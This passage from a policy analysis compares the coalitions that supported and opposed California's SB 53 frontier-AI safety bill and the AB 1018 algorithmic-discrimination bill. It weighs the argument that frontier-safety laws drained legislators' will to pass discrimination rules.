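(Tech Oversight appears under slightly different names on the two lists. Encode appears three times on SB 53's.)

The overlap is small, seven out of 57, or about 12%. Another supporter of AB 1018, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, isn't on the committee's list for SB 53 but signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill (Encode (2025)). Most of the 23 organizations that signed the letter work on children's safety or privacy. The signatories argued that legislators had failed to regulate social media in time and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI, and they didn't mention discrimination.

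Two of the seven, the large union SEIU California and TechEquity Action, sponsored AB 1018 and so had the most to lose if SB 53 harmed it. If they had believed that SB 53 would use up legislators' patience with AI bills, they could have stayed off the list. They might have had tactical reasons to join it, such as goodwill with Wiener, but they probably wouldn't have publicly supported a bill they expected to keep their own from passing.

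Economic Security California Action went further and sponsored SB 53. Its director, Teri Olle, had signed the April letter for AB 1018. In a press release from Encode, she said SB 53 would make AI safe, but she said more about CalCompute, a part of the bill that would give people outside "a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" access to powerful computers. SB 53 therefore offered something to groups that care about economic fairness, though it did not address discrimination.

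The civil-rights groups in the last column of the table didn't necessarily oppose SB 53. All nine of its listed opponents were business groups, and a small legal organization may only have time for bills in its own field. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the other AI safety organizations that backed SB 53 are all missing from AB 1018's list, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to discrimination. Some groups that work on bias are missing from that list too. One is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported SB 53 and whose president, Merve Hickok, had warned Congress in 2023 that AI systems were making discriminatory decisions.

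The two bills' opponents overlapped much more. Eight of the nine groups that opposed SB 53 also opposed AB 1018, as did dozens of hospitals, banks, insurers and local chambers of commerce.

The University of California's position shows why a supporter of SB 53 might not want AB 1018. The university supported SB 53, under which it could end up hosting CalCompute. It opposed AB 1018 , which would have required its hospitals to audit and explain their software, at an estimated cost of $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that.

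### Did the frontier laws use up the will to act?

In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (August 2024), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that if SB 1047 passed, legislators would be tempted to say "Great, AI has been taken care of" and forget about bias, deepfakes and other problems. He still supported the bill because he thought its defeat would teach everyone that the technology companies always win.

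Discrimination bills did badly even without a frontier-safety law, so their failures don't by themselves support Marcus's argument, which implies that they should do worse once such a law has passed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's first attempt, AB 331, was much the same bill as AB 2930, and it died in committee in 2023, before Wiener had introduced SB 1047 (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*). Colorado, Virginia and Texas had no frontier-safety law, and they repealed, vetoed or greatly weakened their discrimination measures. Connecticut put both kinds of rules in a single act.

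Advocates who lost these fights blamed industry rather than the frontier-safety laws. When Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025, Gordon spoke of "massive industry opposition" to it, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). The long list of opponents supports that description. AB 2930 had also drawn opposition from nearly 100 companies that had not opposed SB 1047, including a dating app and a drugmaker.

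A weaker version of Marcus's worry is more plausible. SB 53 may have taken up time that Governor Newsom's staff would otherwise have spent on AB 1018. Johnson, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, reports that Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments to SB 53. Those amendments came out a week before Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018, partly to negotiate with the same office. But she then had another year, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still lists AB 1018 as dead.
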